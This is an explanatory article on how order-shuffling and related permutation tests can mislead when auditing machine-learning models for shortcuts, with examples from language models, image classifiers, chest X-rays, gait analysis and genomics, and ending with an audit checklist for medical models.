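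## Why can the test give a false answer?

Shuffling can lower a model's score even when the model got little of that score from the order, and it can leave the score unchanged even when the model relies on the order. If the order is arbitrary, the first error is a false alarm and the second is false reassurance. If the order is meaningful, the first error makes the model look better than it is, because users take the drop as a sign that the model follows the course of a heart rate or the sequence of a protein.

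### Shuffled inputs unlike any training example

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), later retitled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*, described how shuffling a feature's values can force a model to make predictions for inputs unlike its training data. Suppose a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column between patients creates pregnant men, and the measured importance of pregnancy then depends partly on the model's predictions for them, which no training example constrained.

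In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, five of which had a weight of 1. When two of these five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, value shuffles on random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

In a simpler simulation, the outcome is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ has no effect but is strongly correlated with x₁, so the training data lie along a diagonal. Shuffling the values of x₂ creates points far from the diagonal, such as x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1. A random forest averages many decision trees, and at such a point each tree can only average training examples from one end of the diagonal or the other. Some trees predict about 0.9, which is right, and others predict about 0.1. The wrong predictions raise the forest's error, so x₂ looks important.

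More test data doesn't solve the problem. In *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) proved that, for a linear model, the importance that shuffling assigns to a useless but correlated feature does not shrink to zero as the test set grows. In their simulations with a neural network, when features were correlated, shuffling their values led to more than the intended 5% of useless features being classed as significant, although the ranking of the features hardly suffered.

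How much a shuffle forces the model to extrapolate depends on how the training inputs were ordered. If clerks entered the items of a list at random, a shuffled list looks like any other, and the model doesn't have to extrapolate. If the training lists followed a convention, or if neighbouring readings resemble each other, shuffling creates inputs very unlike those the model was trained on.

If the order is arbitrary, a changed prediction shows that the model depends on the layout, even if the shuffled input is unfamiliar. This dependence matters if another program could produce the new layout. But unfamiliar inputs make it harder to tell what produced the model's score on the original inputs. If the score falls sharply after shuffling, the model may have exploited the order, or it may only handle unfamiliar inputs poorly.

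Retraining on shuffled inputs makes them familiar to the model, but *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) points out that a model that had seen such inputs in training would be a different model. The test would then measure the retrained model's reliance on order, not the original's.

For value shuffles, the usual remedy is to create only plausible combinations. Chamma and colleagues predict a feature from the other features, shuffle only the prediction errors between examples, and add them back. A child with a predicted weight of 20 kilograms might then get 17 or 24 kilograms instead of an adult's 80. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that this can still produce impossible values, such as a negative weight if the child gets an adult's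 error of −25 kilograms. To prevent this, they convert each feature to a normal distribution by rank, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert the results back, so no value can leave the observed range. The new data provably follow the original distribution if the converted features follow a multivariate normal distribution.

A tester can likewise limit an order shuffle to orders that could have occurred. If the order is arbitrary, the tester can number a molecule's atoms with a different chemistry program or arrange a table in the order that a different hospital exports it. For overnight heart rates, the tester can subtract the average rate at each time of night, shuffle what remains and add the averages back, so that each new reading is still plausible for its hour.

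A classifier trained to tell shuffled inputs from intact ones can also help measure how unfamiliar the shuffled inputs are. If a good classifier can't tell them apart, unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain a drop in the model's performance.

### Shuffled inputs without a correct answer

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, discuss the sentence "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." The model must say who "he" is, and the correct answer is Sid. After a complete shuffle of the words, nobody can tell who explained the theory, so the question has no answer. If the shuffle swaps only the two names, the correct answer becomes Mark, but a model that answers Mark is marked wrong because the label is still Sid.

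Even an ideal model would score about 50% if shuffling the words in each sentence left it to guess between two names. The drop in score would show that the task needs word order, but we would learn little about how well the model reads. ChatNT's score of 0.502 on shuffled DNA was hard to interpret for the same reason.

This problem doesn't arise when the order is arbitrary, because shuffling then leaves the correct answer unchanged. When the order is meaningful, the tester can choose rearrangements with a known effect, such as swapping the names and expecting the answer to switch. The tester can also check the model's confidence. If a shuffled sentence has no answer, a good model should give both names a probability near 50%, and a model that still gives "Sid" a probability of 95% is probably ignoring word order.

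The tester can also ask people to answer the shuffled inputs, with the option to say that they can't. If people answer most of them correctly, the original labels still fit the shuffled inputs.

### Image patches and the model's architecture

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made this comparison with photographs. They cut each image into a grid of square patches and shuffled the patches to break up the shapes of objects. Twenty people and a range of neural networks sorted 800 images into 16 categories. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and could answer "not clear". The table shows the share of their original accuracy that they kept:

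| | 3 × 3 patches | 6 × 6 patches |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% |

People could still recognise the subject of most of the shuffled images. The two versions of ResNet50 have the same architecture, and shuffling removed the same information from their inputs, yet one kept more than twice as much of its accuracy as the other. Burgert and colleagues suggest that stronger regularisation and more varied training images caused the difference. They also warn that some common ways of varying training images, such as blanking out squares, resemble patch shuffling. A network trained this way may do better on shuffled images simply because its training images also had square edges in odd places.

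A change in training can have a large effect on a model's accuracy on shuffled images. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) trained the convolutional network ConvNeXt on images containing patches from other images. Its accuracy on shuffled images was up to about 20 points higher than the ordinary version's, and about the same as that of the transformer Swin.

The direction of the cuts matters as well. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, compared an 8 × 8 grid of square patches with diamond-shaped patches of similar size, which they got by turning the grid 45 degrees:

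| Network | Intact | Squares shuffled | Diamonds shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.990 | 0.186 | 0.070 |
| VGG19 | 0.983 | 0.218 | 0.147 |
| ResNet50 | 0.990 | 0.763 | 0.066 |
| ViT B16 | 0.994 | 0.910 | 0.713 |
| EVA02 | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.841 |

All five networks were almost perfect on intact images, but their scores on shuffled squares ranged from 0.186 to 0.973. Heinert and colleagues conclude that square patches are a poor way to isolate texture, because the task is very hard for some architectures and almost trivial for others. ResNet50's fall from 0.763 on one shuffle to 0.066 on the other can't be due to the loss of the objects' overall shape, since both shuffles destroy it. Vision transformers may have an advantage with squares because they cut every image into small squares themselves, so a shuffle that cuts along the same lines leaves each of those squares intact.

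Heinert and colleagues also trained a ResNet101 on shuffled squares, and it scored 0.858 on such images. An ordinary ResNet101 scored 0.989 on intact images and 0.664 on shuffled ones, a fall of 0.325. Training on shuffled images thus recovered 0.194 of the fall, or about 60%. This is only a rough estimate of how much of the fall was due to unfamiliarity, because the two networks' training also differed in other ways.

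A model's architecture can also affect the result when the test retrains it on shuffled input. In *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022), a vision transformer trained on images all shuffled by the same permutation was as accurate as one trained on the originals, but two convolutional networks did much worse on the shuffled images.

A tester therefore shouldn't rank different architectures by how far their scores fall. It is safer to compare each model's fall after shuffling with its fall after similar damage that keeps the patches in order. Burgert and colleagues, for example, rotated each patch in place, which breaks the edges between patches without moving the patches. If rotation lowers a model's score as much as shuffling does, the broken edges may explain the whole fall. The tester should also try more than one shape of patch, because a result that depends on the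 angle of the cuts is weak evidence about whether the model relies on order.

### Order information that survives the shuffle

An unchanged score is misleading if the model can still recover the original order from the shuffled input. A plain shuffle did not remove the zero padding in the population-genetics networks or the timestamps in event sequences, and the shuffled text used to train language models contained subtler traces of the original order.

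In 2021, Sinha and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on sentences with shuffled words and then fine-tuned it on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. It scored on average only 3.3 points lower than a model trained on normal text, which suggested that language models hardly need word order. But a version without position codes scored 18.6 points lower, so the shuffled text probably still contained some information about order.

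Ravishankar and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence, given a model's vectors for those words. With 10,000 training examples, the probe was right 80.4% of the time for the normal model, 71.8% for the model trained on shuffled words, and 50.2%, about chance, for the model without position codes. They had not fine-tuned the models, so the model trained on shuffled words must have learned something about order from the shuffled text.

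They identified three sources:

- **Word fragments.** Language models split rare words into pieces, such as "shuff" and "ling". Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before this split, so the pieces of a word stayed together in the right order.
- **Accidental neighbours.** In a uniform shuffle of n words, each pair of neighbours stays together in the same order with probability 1/n. This is 4% for a sentence of 25 words but 20% for a sentence of five.
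- **Sentence length.** Some words are more common in short sentences. "Thank", for instance, often occurs in "thank you". A word therefore gives a hint about how far away the end of the sentence is.

Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on randomly drawn words to check the effect of sentence length. The position codes showed no pattern when all the words came from the same distribution, but a pattern appeared when short and long sentences used different distributions, even though no sentence had a real word order.

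The GLUE scores were also good partly because of the choice of tasks. Training on shuffled words again lowered scores only slightly on two further tasks, by 1.75 points on average, but it lowered them by 8.1 points on a group of tasks that depend more on context, including sentences like the one about Sid and Mark.

To prevent such leaks, testers should shuffle the pieces that the model receives after all preprocessing. They should also list everything that moves with an element or stays behind, such as a timestamp, an index, a capital letter at the start of a sentence or the length of the input. They can then remove each item from both the intact and the shuffled inputs and see whether the result changes. For short inputs, they can exclude shuffles that leave many neighbours together.

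### Cues that back each other up

A model may rely on the order and still keep its score because a second cue takes over. Suppose a hospital's software lists the main diagnosis first and also marks it with a flag. A model finds the main diagnosis by either cue and predicts the outcome from it:

| | Flag present | Flag removed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact order | 90% | 90% |
| Shuffled order | 90% | 60% |

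Neither shuffling the order alone nor removing the flag alone changes the score. A tester who tried only these two changes separately would conclude that the model uses neither cue. Making both changes together lowers the score by 30 points, which shows that those points depend on having at least one of the cues.

A model that can use either of two cues may keep its score when shuffling removes one of them. If both cues are conventions of one hospital's software, the unchanged score is falsely reassuring, because the model could fail at a hospital that uses neither. If the cues are the order of a patient's symptoms and the recorded date of each one, both are sound evidence, and it is reasonable for the model to use either.

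Retraining can hide redundant cues even more thoroughly, because the new model can learn to use whatever remains. Hooker and Mentch calculated the size of this effect for linear models. After retraining, only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict still counts. If two features have a correlation ρ and are independent of the rest, that part is

1 − ρ²

of the feature's variance. With ρ = 0.9 it is 19%, so each feature seems to have about a fifth of the importance it would have had on its own, even if the pair is essential.

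Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling correlated features jointly and retraining. For an order shuffle, the tester should test each suspected companion cue both alone and together with the order, as in the table. When there are many such cues, removing them all first is quicker. If the shuffle then lowers the score, the tester can restore the cues one at a time to see which of them had compensated for the lost order. Inputs in which the cues conflict can show which cue the model follows.

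### Stable scores, stable answers and stable representations

Opposite changes can cancel out between groups of patients as well as between individuals. Suppose one hospital lists the most serious diagnosis first and another lists it last. A model trained mainly on data from the first hospital gives extra weight to whichever diagnosis comes first, which raises its accuracy by 10 points there and lowers it by 10 points at the other hospital. If both hospitals have equally many test patients, shuffling removes both effects and leaves the average accuracy unchanged. The change rate would still show that shuffling altered predictions, and separate scores for each hospital would show that accuracy fell at one and rose at the other.

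A model may still be sensitive to order internally even if its answers stay the same when the input is shuffled. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 language models lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with irrelevant ones, and asked for results such as G(F(3)). The order of the rules is arbitrary because the answer is −2 however they are listed. Each model received 100 problems in the same 50 orders.

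Tao averaged each model's internal vectors over the whole problem text, before the model began its answer, and calculated

separation = variance between orders / variance between problems within an order

For example, suppose the vectors are single numbers, and two problems have the values 1 and 3 in one order and 5 and 7 in another. The averages for the two orders are 2 and 6, so the variance between orders is 4. The variance within each order is 1, and the separation is 4.

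More accurate models tended to have higher separation. The rank correlation between accuracy and separation was 0.86 for the easiest set of problems, 0.73 with more irrelevant rules and 0.62 with longer chains of rules. Adjusting for model size lowered the correlation for the longer chains to 0.47, and it was no longer significant. Tao stresses that the results don't show that representing the order helps a model reason, and that the measure may pick up superficial traces of position.

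These traces of order in the vectors are harmless if people only use the answers. They could matter if someone trains another model on the vectors, because that model might learn the order as a shortcut. The tester should therefore apply the shuffle test to whatever output people will use, whether that is an answer, a probability or a vector.

### Failing to find a shortcut

Training a model on shuffled inputs is one of a family of tests that give a model only part of the information in each input, such as a question without its image. If the restricted model does well, the dataset can be solved in an unintended way. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) explains why a restricted model can also fail on a dataset full of shortcuts, so its failure doesn't show that the dataset has none.

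They used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. To each pair they added two code words, one per sentence, which together gave away the answer:

| First sentence | Second has B | Second has D | Second has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has A | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
| Has C | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
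| Has E | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

Every code word occurs equally often with each answer, so the code word in one sentence doesn't help a model predict the answer. But the two code words together do, so a model given both sentences can get every answer right without understanding either one.

Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in the real data. A model given only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so the model now solved 15% of the examples that had seemed too hard for a shortcut. In one example the noun was "camera", and the model correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" as contradicting the first sentence, apparently because children in the training data smile at cameras.

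Suppose order is meaningful, and a model trained on shuffled sequences performs at chance while one trained on intact sequences does very well. This shows that composition alone is not enough, but it doesn't prove that the better model has learned the biology. That model may be using a trivial shortcut, such as two elements in a certain order, which the other model could not have found because shuffling destroys it. When order is arbitrary, an unchanged score rules out only a shortcut that the particular shuffle would have destroyed.

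No finite set of tests can rule out every shortcut, so a tester should name the cue that a test could detect and limit the conclusion to that cue. The tester can then test a trained model directly with a challenge set, in which a suspected shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

### Planting a shortcut as a positive control

When a shuffle leaves the score unchanged, the tester needs to know whether the test could have detected a shortcut. Laboratories answer such questions with a *positive control*, a sample known to contain what the test is meant to detect. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol for making one from ordinary text data. The paper uses it to evaluate methods that highlight the words most important to a prediction, but the protocol's first steps suit shuffling tests just as well.

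One of their shortcuts depends only on order. It uses two new marker words, called "red" and "blue" here. If "red" comes before "blue", the label is 0, and if "blue" comes first, the label is 1. The steps are as follows:

1. Copy some examples from the original data, insert both markers at random places, and set the label according to the rule, whatever the text says.
2. Add these examples to the original training data. Bastings and colleagues made their datasets 20% larger in this way.
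3. Insert a single marker into some of the original examples without changing their labels, so that the model also sees markers that predict nothing.
4. Make a separate test set in which every example contains the shortcut.
5. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
6. Check that both do about equally well on ordinary test examples.
7. Check that the model trained on mixed data gets nearly everything right on the shortcut test set, while the other model performs at chance.

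Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut in three datasets, two of film reviews and one of toxic comments. Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on every shortcut test set, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. On ordinary examples, the planted shortcuts lowered scores by at most 0.6 points on average.

Both scores in step 7 are necessary. The near-perfect score shows that the model has learned the shortcut, and the chance score shows that nothing else in those examples reveals the answer. Without this check, a shuffle that had no effect could mean the model had never learned the shortcut.

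The tester can now run the shuffling test on the model with the planted shortcut and compare the result with what it should be:

| Change to the shortcut test set | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None, but run through the shuffling code | 100% |
| Swap the two markers | 0% |
| Shuffle all the words | 50% |
| Shuffle blocks of 100 words, with the markers ten words apart | 95% |

A full shuffle reverses the markers half of the time. Swapping only the markers always reverses them, and it produces an input just like those in the training data, so unfamiliar input can't explain the fall in score. With blocks of 100 words, a block edge separates the markers in 10% of examples, so shuffling the blocks reverses them in only 5%. The test would still detect a shortcut that decides every example. But if a natural shortcut of the same length decided only one example in 25, the score would fall by just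 0.2 points, which could easily go unnoticed.

The model trained on the original data never learned what the markers mean, so any change in its answers must have another cause, such as the strangeness of the shuffled text. The rate at which its answers change is a baseline for the other model.

The same approach works for scientific data. To check the test on data with an arbitrary order, a chemist could number all atoms at random and then give the number 1 to a reacting atom in 20%, 40% or 75% of the molecules. Training a model on each version would show how strong the shortcut has to be before the test detects it. To check the test on data with a meaningful order, a researcher could add two brief pulses of different shapes to EEG recordings and label each recording by their order. Varying the time between the pulses would show which patterns the test can detect with a given block length.

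A planted shortcut is usually easier to detect than a natural one, because it always gives the right answer and no other cue supplies the same answer. A test that detects a planted shortcut may therefore still miss a weaker one. But if the test misses a planted shortcut that the model has clearly learned, the tester can't conclude anything from an unchanged score on the real data until the test is fixed.

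## Which shortcuts does order shuffling miss?

Order shuffling misses any shortcut that works equally well in every order. Suppose a model cuts a chest X-ray into patches, gives each patch a score and bases its diagnosis on the highest score. This model is permutation invariant, so shuffling the patches can't change its predictions. But if the highest scores go to patches that show a plastic tube, the model is detecting a treatment rather than a disease.

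A model may still rely on shortcuts in the content even if shuffling an arbitrary order leaves its score unchanged or shuffling a meaningful order lowers it, so finding these shortcuts takes other checks.

### Chest drains

In a pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that detected pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes, and many of the cases it had missed showed no drain. Its AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 without one. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this gap because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so patients without a drain need the diagnosis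 most.

The gap alone doesn't prove that the network relied on drains, because the untreated cases may also have been harder to see. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) tested this more directly. They trained a network on X-rays in which 75% of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the others did not. The network's AUC was 0.995 on a small test set where only the patients with pneumothorax had drains, and 0.226 on another small set where only the patients without pneumothorax had them. A model that relied only on drains would have scored 1 on the first set and 0 on the second.

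The network had also learned real signs of the disease. When Kina and Petersen adjusted its predictions separately for patients with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups, the AUC was 0.73 on both test sets. This adjustment only works if someone records whether each new patient has a drain.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the outputs of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and medical text. The classifier's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the original study.

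This is not reassuring, for two reasons. First, another network had supplied the drain labels for X-rays without pneumothorax, and three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected had a drain despite being labelled as drain-free. Second, they also divided the X-rays without pneumothorax by drain. If they scored each group separately, as seems likely, a model that looked only for drains would have had an AUC of 0.5 in both groups, and so no gap. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested six pretrained models, including MedCLIP, and found that five did better on X-rays with drains.

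### Removing the signal of interest

Another check is to train a new model without the signal of interest. If the new model does almost as well as the original, the original's score is poor evidence that the original uses that signal. Sourget and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still classified chest X-rays well after researchers had masked out the lungs.

In their gait audit, Wang and colleagues applied this check to neurological diseases. Their model of walking patterns (AUC 0.832) barely beat one that used only five measurements, including age and sex (0.812). The median age was 35 for healthy participants and 68 for those with Parkinson's disease. Age alone identified Parkinson's with an AUC of 0.832, compared with 0.699 for the gait model.

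Shuffling each person's strides would probably not have revealed this problem. It doesn't change 27 of the model's 37 features, such as the average stride time and how much it varies. Training without the other ten lowered the AUC only from 0.832 to 0.822.

The order of strides is meaningful, and it did seem to help with one disease, Huntington's. There, order-dependent features accounted for almost a third of the model's decisions, and adjusting all the features for age and walking speed lowered the AUC only from 0.812 to 0.804. This result comes from 19 patients, and nobody has yet repeated it on another group.

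The model without the signal must be a good one, or the comparison will overstate the original model's advantage. Wang and colleagues first used a random forest on the five body measurements and got an AUC of 0.751. The AUC rose to 0.812 when they tried the same four types of model they had used on the gait data and kept the best.

In crop genetics, the shortcut is family relatedness. Breeders use genetic markers, which are sites where plants differ, to predict traits such as yield. In *Deep neural networks for genomic prediction do not estimate marker effects*, Ubbens, Parkin and colleagues (2021) trained a network without giving it the marker values. Its input was the known trait of one training plant and, for each marker, a 1 if that plant matched the new plant or a 0 if it differed. The network made one prediction from each training plant and averaged them.

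On four datasets of lentils, wheat and a species of mustard, this network predicted about as well as a network of similar design that saw the marker values. Ubbens and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on how closely plants are related. Their experiment shows that matches between plants are enough to predict this well, but doesn't prove that the ordinary network used nothing else. The restricted network could also give some markers more weight than others, so it may have learned some marker effects indirectly.

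Relatedness is useful evidence when the new plants belong to the same families as the training plants, but it is of little use for plants from an unrelated family. Order shuffling can't detect this shortcut, because if a tester reorders the markers in the same way for every plant and retrains the network, any two plants still match at as many markers as before.

### Swapping whole inputs between examples

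When a model receives several inputs, a value shuffle of one whole input tests whether the model uses that input. Avdiunina, Jamal and colleagues (2025) did this in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* with models that predict whether a molecule acts on a kinase, a type of protein that many cancer drugs target. Each of their 24,491 examples paired a molecule with a kinase.

Shuffling the proteins between the training examples hardly changed the F1 score or the AUC on intact test examples, although the Matthews correlation fell noticeably. Shuffling the molecules lowered all three scores much more, and the Matthews correlation dropped to about chance. The models had therefore mainly learned which molecules tend to act on kinases in general. That knowledge is of little use to a chemist who wants a drug that acts on one kinase but not the others.

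A tester who looked only at F1 could easily miss that a model had stopped distinguishing active pairs from inactive ones. If 80 of 100 pairs are active, a model that labels every pair active has an F1 score of 0.89 but a Matthews correlation of 0.

The models did make some use of the proteins. F1 and AUC fell further when Avdiunina and colleagues shuffled the proteins only in the test examples than when they shuffled them in training. A model trained on intact pairs had therefore learned to rely a little on the protein, which a model trained on shuffled proteins had learned to ignore.

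Shuffling the order of a protein's amino acids preserves their composition, so an unchanged score could mean that the model relies on composition alone. Swapping whole proteins changes both order and composition, so an unchanged score after a swap can't be explained that way.

P-TEAM, a model that predicts how strongly immune cells called T cells react to mutated protein fragments, passes this check. In *Predicting T cell receptor functionality against mutant epitopes*, Drost, Dorigatti and colleagues (2024) replaced part of each T cell's receptor with the same part of another receptor chosen at random. The rank correlation between predicted and measured reactions fell by 0.366, so the model used the receptor.

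A drop in performance after a value shuffle doesn't show that the model uses the input for a good reason. A model that relies on a hospital's watermark on X-rays would also do worse if a tester swapped the X-rays between patients.

### Shuffling labels within groups

A model can pass an ordinary label shuffle by relying on a shortcut. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning predictions*, proposed shuffling the labels only among people who share a known confounder, such as age. This preserves the link between age and disease. The algorithm has five steps:

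1. Divide the people into groups by the confounder, for example young women, young men, older women and older men, and split the data into training and test sets.
2. Shuffle the labels within each group, separately in the training set and the test set.
3. Train a new model on the shuffled training labels.
4. Score it on the shuffled test labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the scores.

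For example, suppose that 80 of 100 older people and 20 of 100 younger people are ill. After the labels are shuffled within each age group, 80 older and 20 younger people are still labeled "ill", but they are no longer necessarily the people who are ill. A model that can only tell older from younger people still gets 80% of the labels right, with an AUC of 0.80. An ordinary label shuffle would give an AUC of about 0.5. The difference shows how much a model can gain from age alone.

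In *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018), Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues applied the method to models that detect Parkinson's disease from 30-second recordings of people walking. The AUC was above 0.81 with the true labels and averaged about 0.7 when they shuffled the labels within age and sex groups. The models had therefore learned something about the disease, but much of their score came from age and sex.

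To estimate the score without the confounder, they use

corrected score = (observed − R) × (S / T) + U

where R and T are the mean and standard deviation of the scores from shuffling within groups, and U and S are the mean and standard deviation from ordinary label shuffles. The corrected score is as many standard deviations above U as the observed score is above R. In the Parkinson's study it was about 0.66. The correction only estimates what the model has learned about the disease, so the model itself still relies on age and sex.

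The method can also test other remedies. When Chaibub Neto and colleagues selected patients and healthy people of similar age and sex, the average score after shuffling within groups fell to about 0.5, so the selection had worked. Weighting people to balance the groups reduced the influence of age and sex but did not remove it.

If the groups are too broad, the method underestimates the problem. For example, a model can still use age differences within an "older" group that covers everyone from 50 to 90. But if the groups are so narrow that everyone in a group has the same label, shuffling changes nothing. The method also works only for recorded confounders.

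### Training on false labels

Many biomedical datasets contain thousands of images or measurements from only a few patients or bacterial strains. If images of one strain appear in both the training and the test set, a model can recognise the strain and recall its label without learning anything about the disease. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, test for this by reassigning labels among whole strains or patients, so that all images from one strain get the same false label. They then train and test a new model on the false labels. The new model should do worse if the original model learned a real signal. If it does just as well, the original accuracy is not evidence of one.

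In one test, a small network learned to separate handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 98.5% accuracy. The shapes of the digits don't make this a natural division, and the network did at least as well on 91% of the 252 ways to split ten digits into two groups of five (p = 0.91). When the researchers rotated the digits 0 to 4 by about 45 degrees, creating a real difference between the groups, p fell to 0.008.

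For real bacteria, the results were less clear:

| Task | Accuracy | p-value | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant or susceptible strains, from microscope images | 72.0% | 0.31 | 0.004 |
| Two antibiotic groups, simple network | 75.0% | 0.105 | 0.0002 |
| Two antibiotic groups, improved network | 77.8% | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Resistant or susceptible *Staphylococcus aureus*, simple network | 80.2% | 0.80 | 0.10 |

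(The last three rows use light spectra of the bacteria.)

The two networks for antibiotic groups differ by less than three points in accuracy, but only the improved one did clearly better with the true labels than with false ones. A high p-value can therefore mean that the model is too weak to find a real signal. The *Staphylococcus* task had only five strains, which allow ten different labellings, so even a perfect model could not have reached p = 0.05.

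A low p-value doesn't rule out a shortcut either. If a laboratory photographed all resistant strains with one microscope and all the others with another, the model would do better with the true labels than with false ones. The gait model, for example, passed its label shuffle even though Wang and colleagues reassigned diagnoses person by person and always tested the model on someone it had not seen. Wadduwage's test can show that a model only recognises individual patients or strains, but it can't detect reliance on a trait that differs between the sick and the healthy.

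### Testing at another site

Testing a model on data from another hospital can reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of. Wadduwage and colleagues cite a study by Zech and colleagues in which pneumonia detectors trained on one hospital's X-rays did worse at other hospitals because they had learned to recognise features specific to the first. Restricted label shuffles and comparisons between patients with and without drains could have found this shortcut only if someone had already suspected it and recorded the relevant feature. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that medical models' failures don't always match the information developers have.

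A drop in performance at another site doesn't identify the cause, though. The new hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients or different rules for recording a diagnosis, any of which could make even a model without shortcuts do worse.

A good result at another site can also mislead, because both sites may share the shortcut. For example, doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study that found the same gap between X-rays with and without drains in two large collections from different hospitals.

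Wang and colleagues repeated their gait audit on 110 people from a second database, which contained only healthy people and people with Parkinson's. The two groups were close in age, and age alone now barely distinguished them, with an AUC of 0.545. A new gait model had an AUC of 0.828, but this was not significantly better than the 0.746 for walking speed alone. A gait model trained on the first database had an AUC of 0.793 on the second, which would have looked like a pass if considered alone.

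Walking speed may or may not count as a shortcut here. Parkinson's disease makes people walk more slowly, so speed is partly a symptom. But age and many other illnesses also slow people down, and a clinic can measure speed without a 37-feature model.

### An order of work for auditing a medical model

1. Is the test set independent? Check that no patient appears in both the training and the test set. If the data come from only a few patients, train on labels reassigned among whole patients to see whether the model merely recognises them.
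2. Could a model score as well without the signal of interest? Train one on age, sex, hospital and treatment alone, and tune it as carefully as the original.
3. Does the model use each of its inputs? Swap one whole input at a time between patients.
4. Does the model rely on the order within an input? Shuffle the order, after deciding whether it is arbitrary or meaningful.
5. How much of the score could a recorded confounder explain? Shuffle the labels among patients who share it, and retrain.
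6. What does the model do when a suspected shortcut and the disease disagree? Test it on sick patients without the shortcut and healthy patients with it.
7. Is there a shortcut that nobody has recorded? Have a clinician look through the errors, or group the images by the model's internal vectors and compare error rates. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax cases in this way, 17% of the images in a group with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in a group with few.
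8. Does the model work elsewhere? Test it at a hospital with different equipment and treatment habits, and repeat steps 2 and 6 there.
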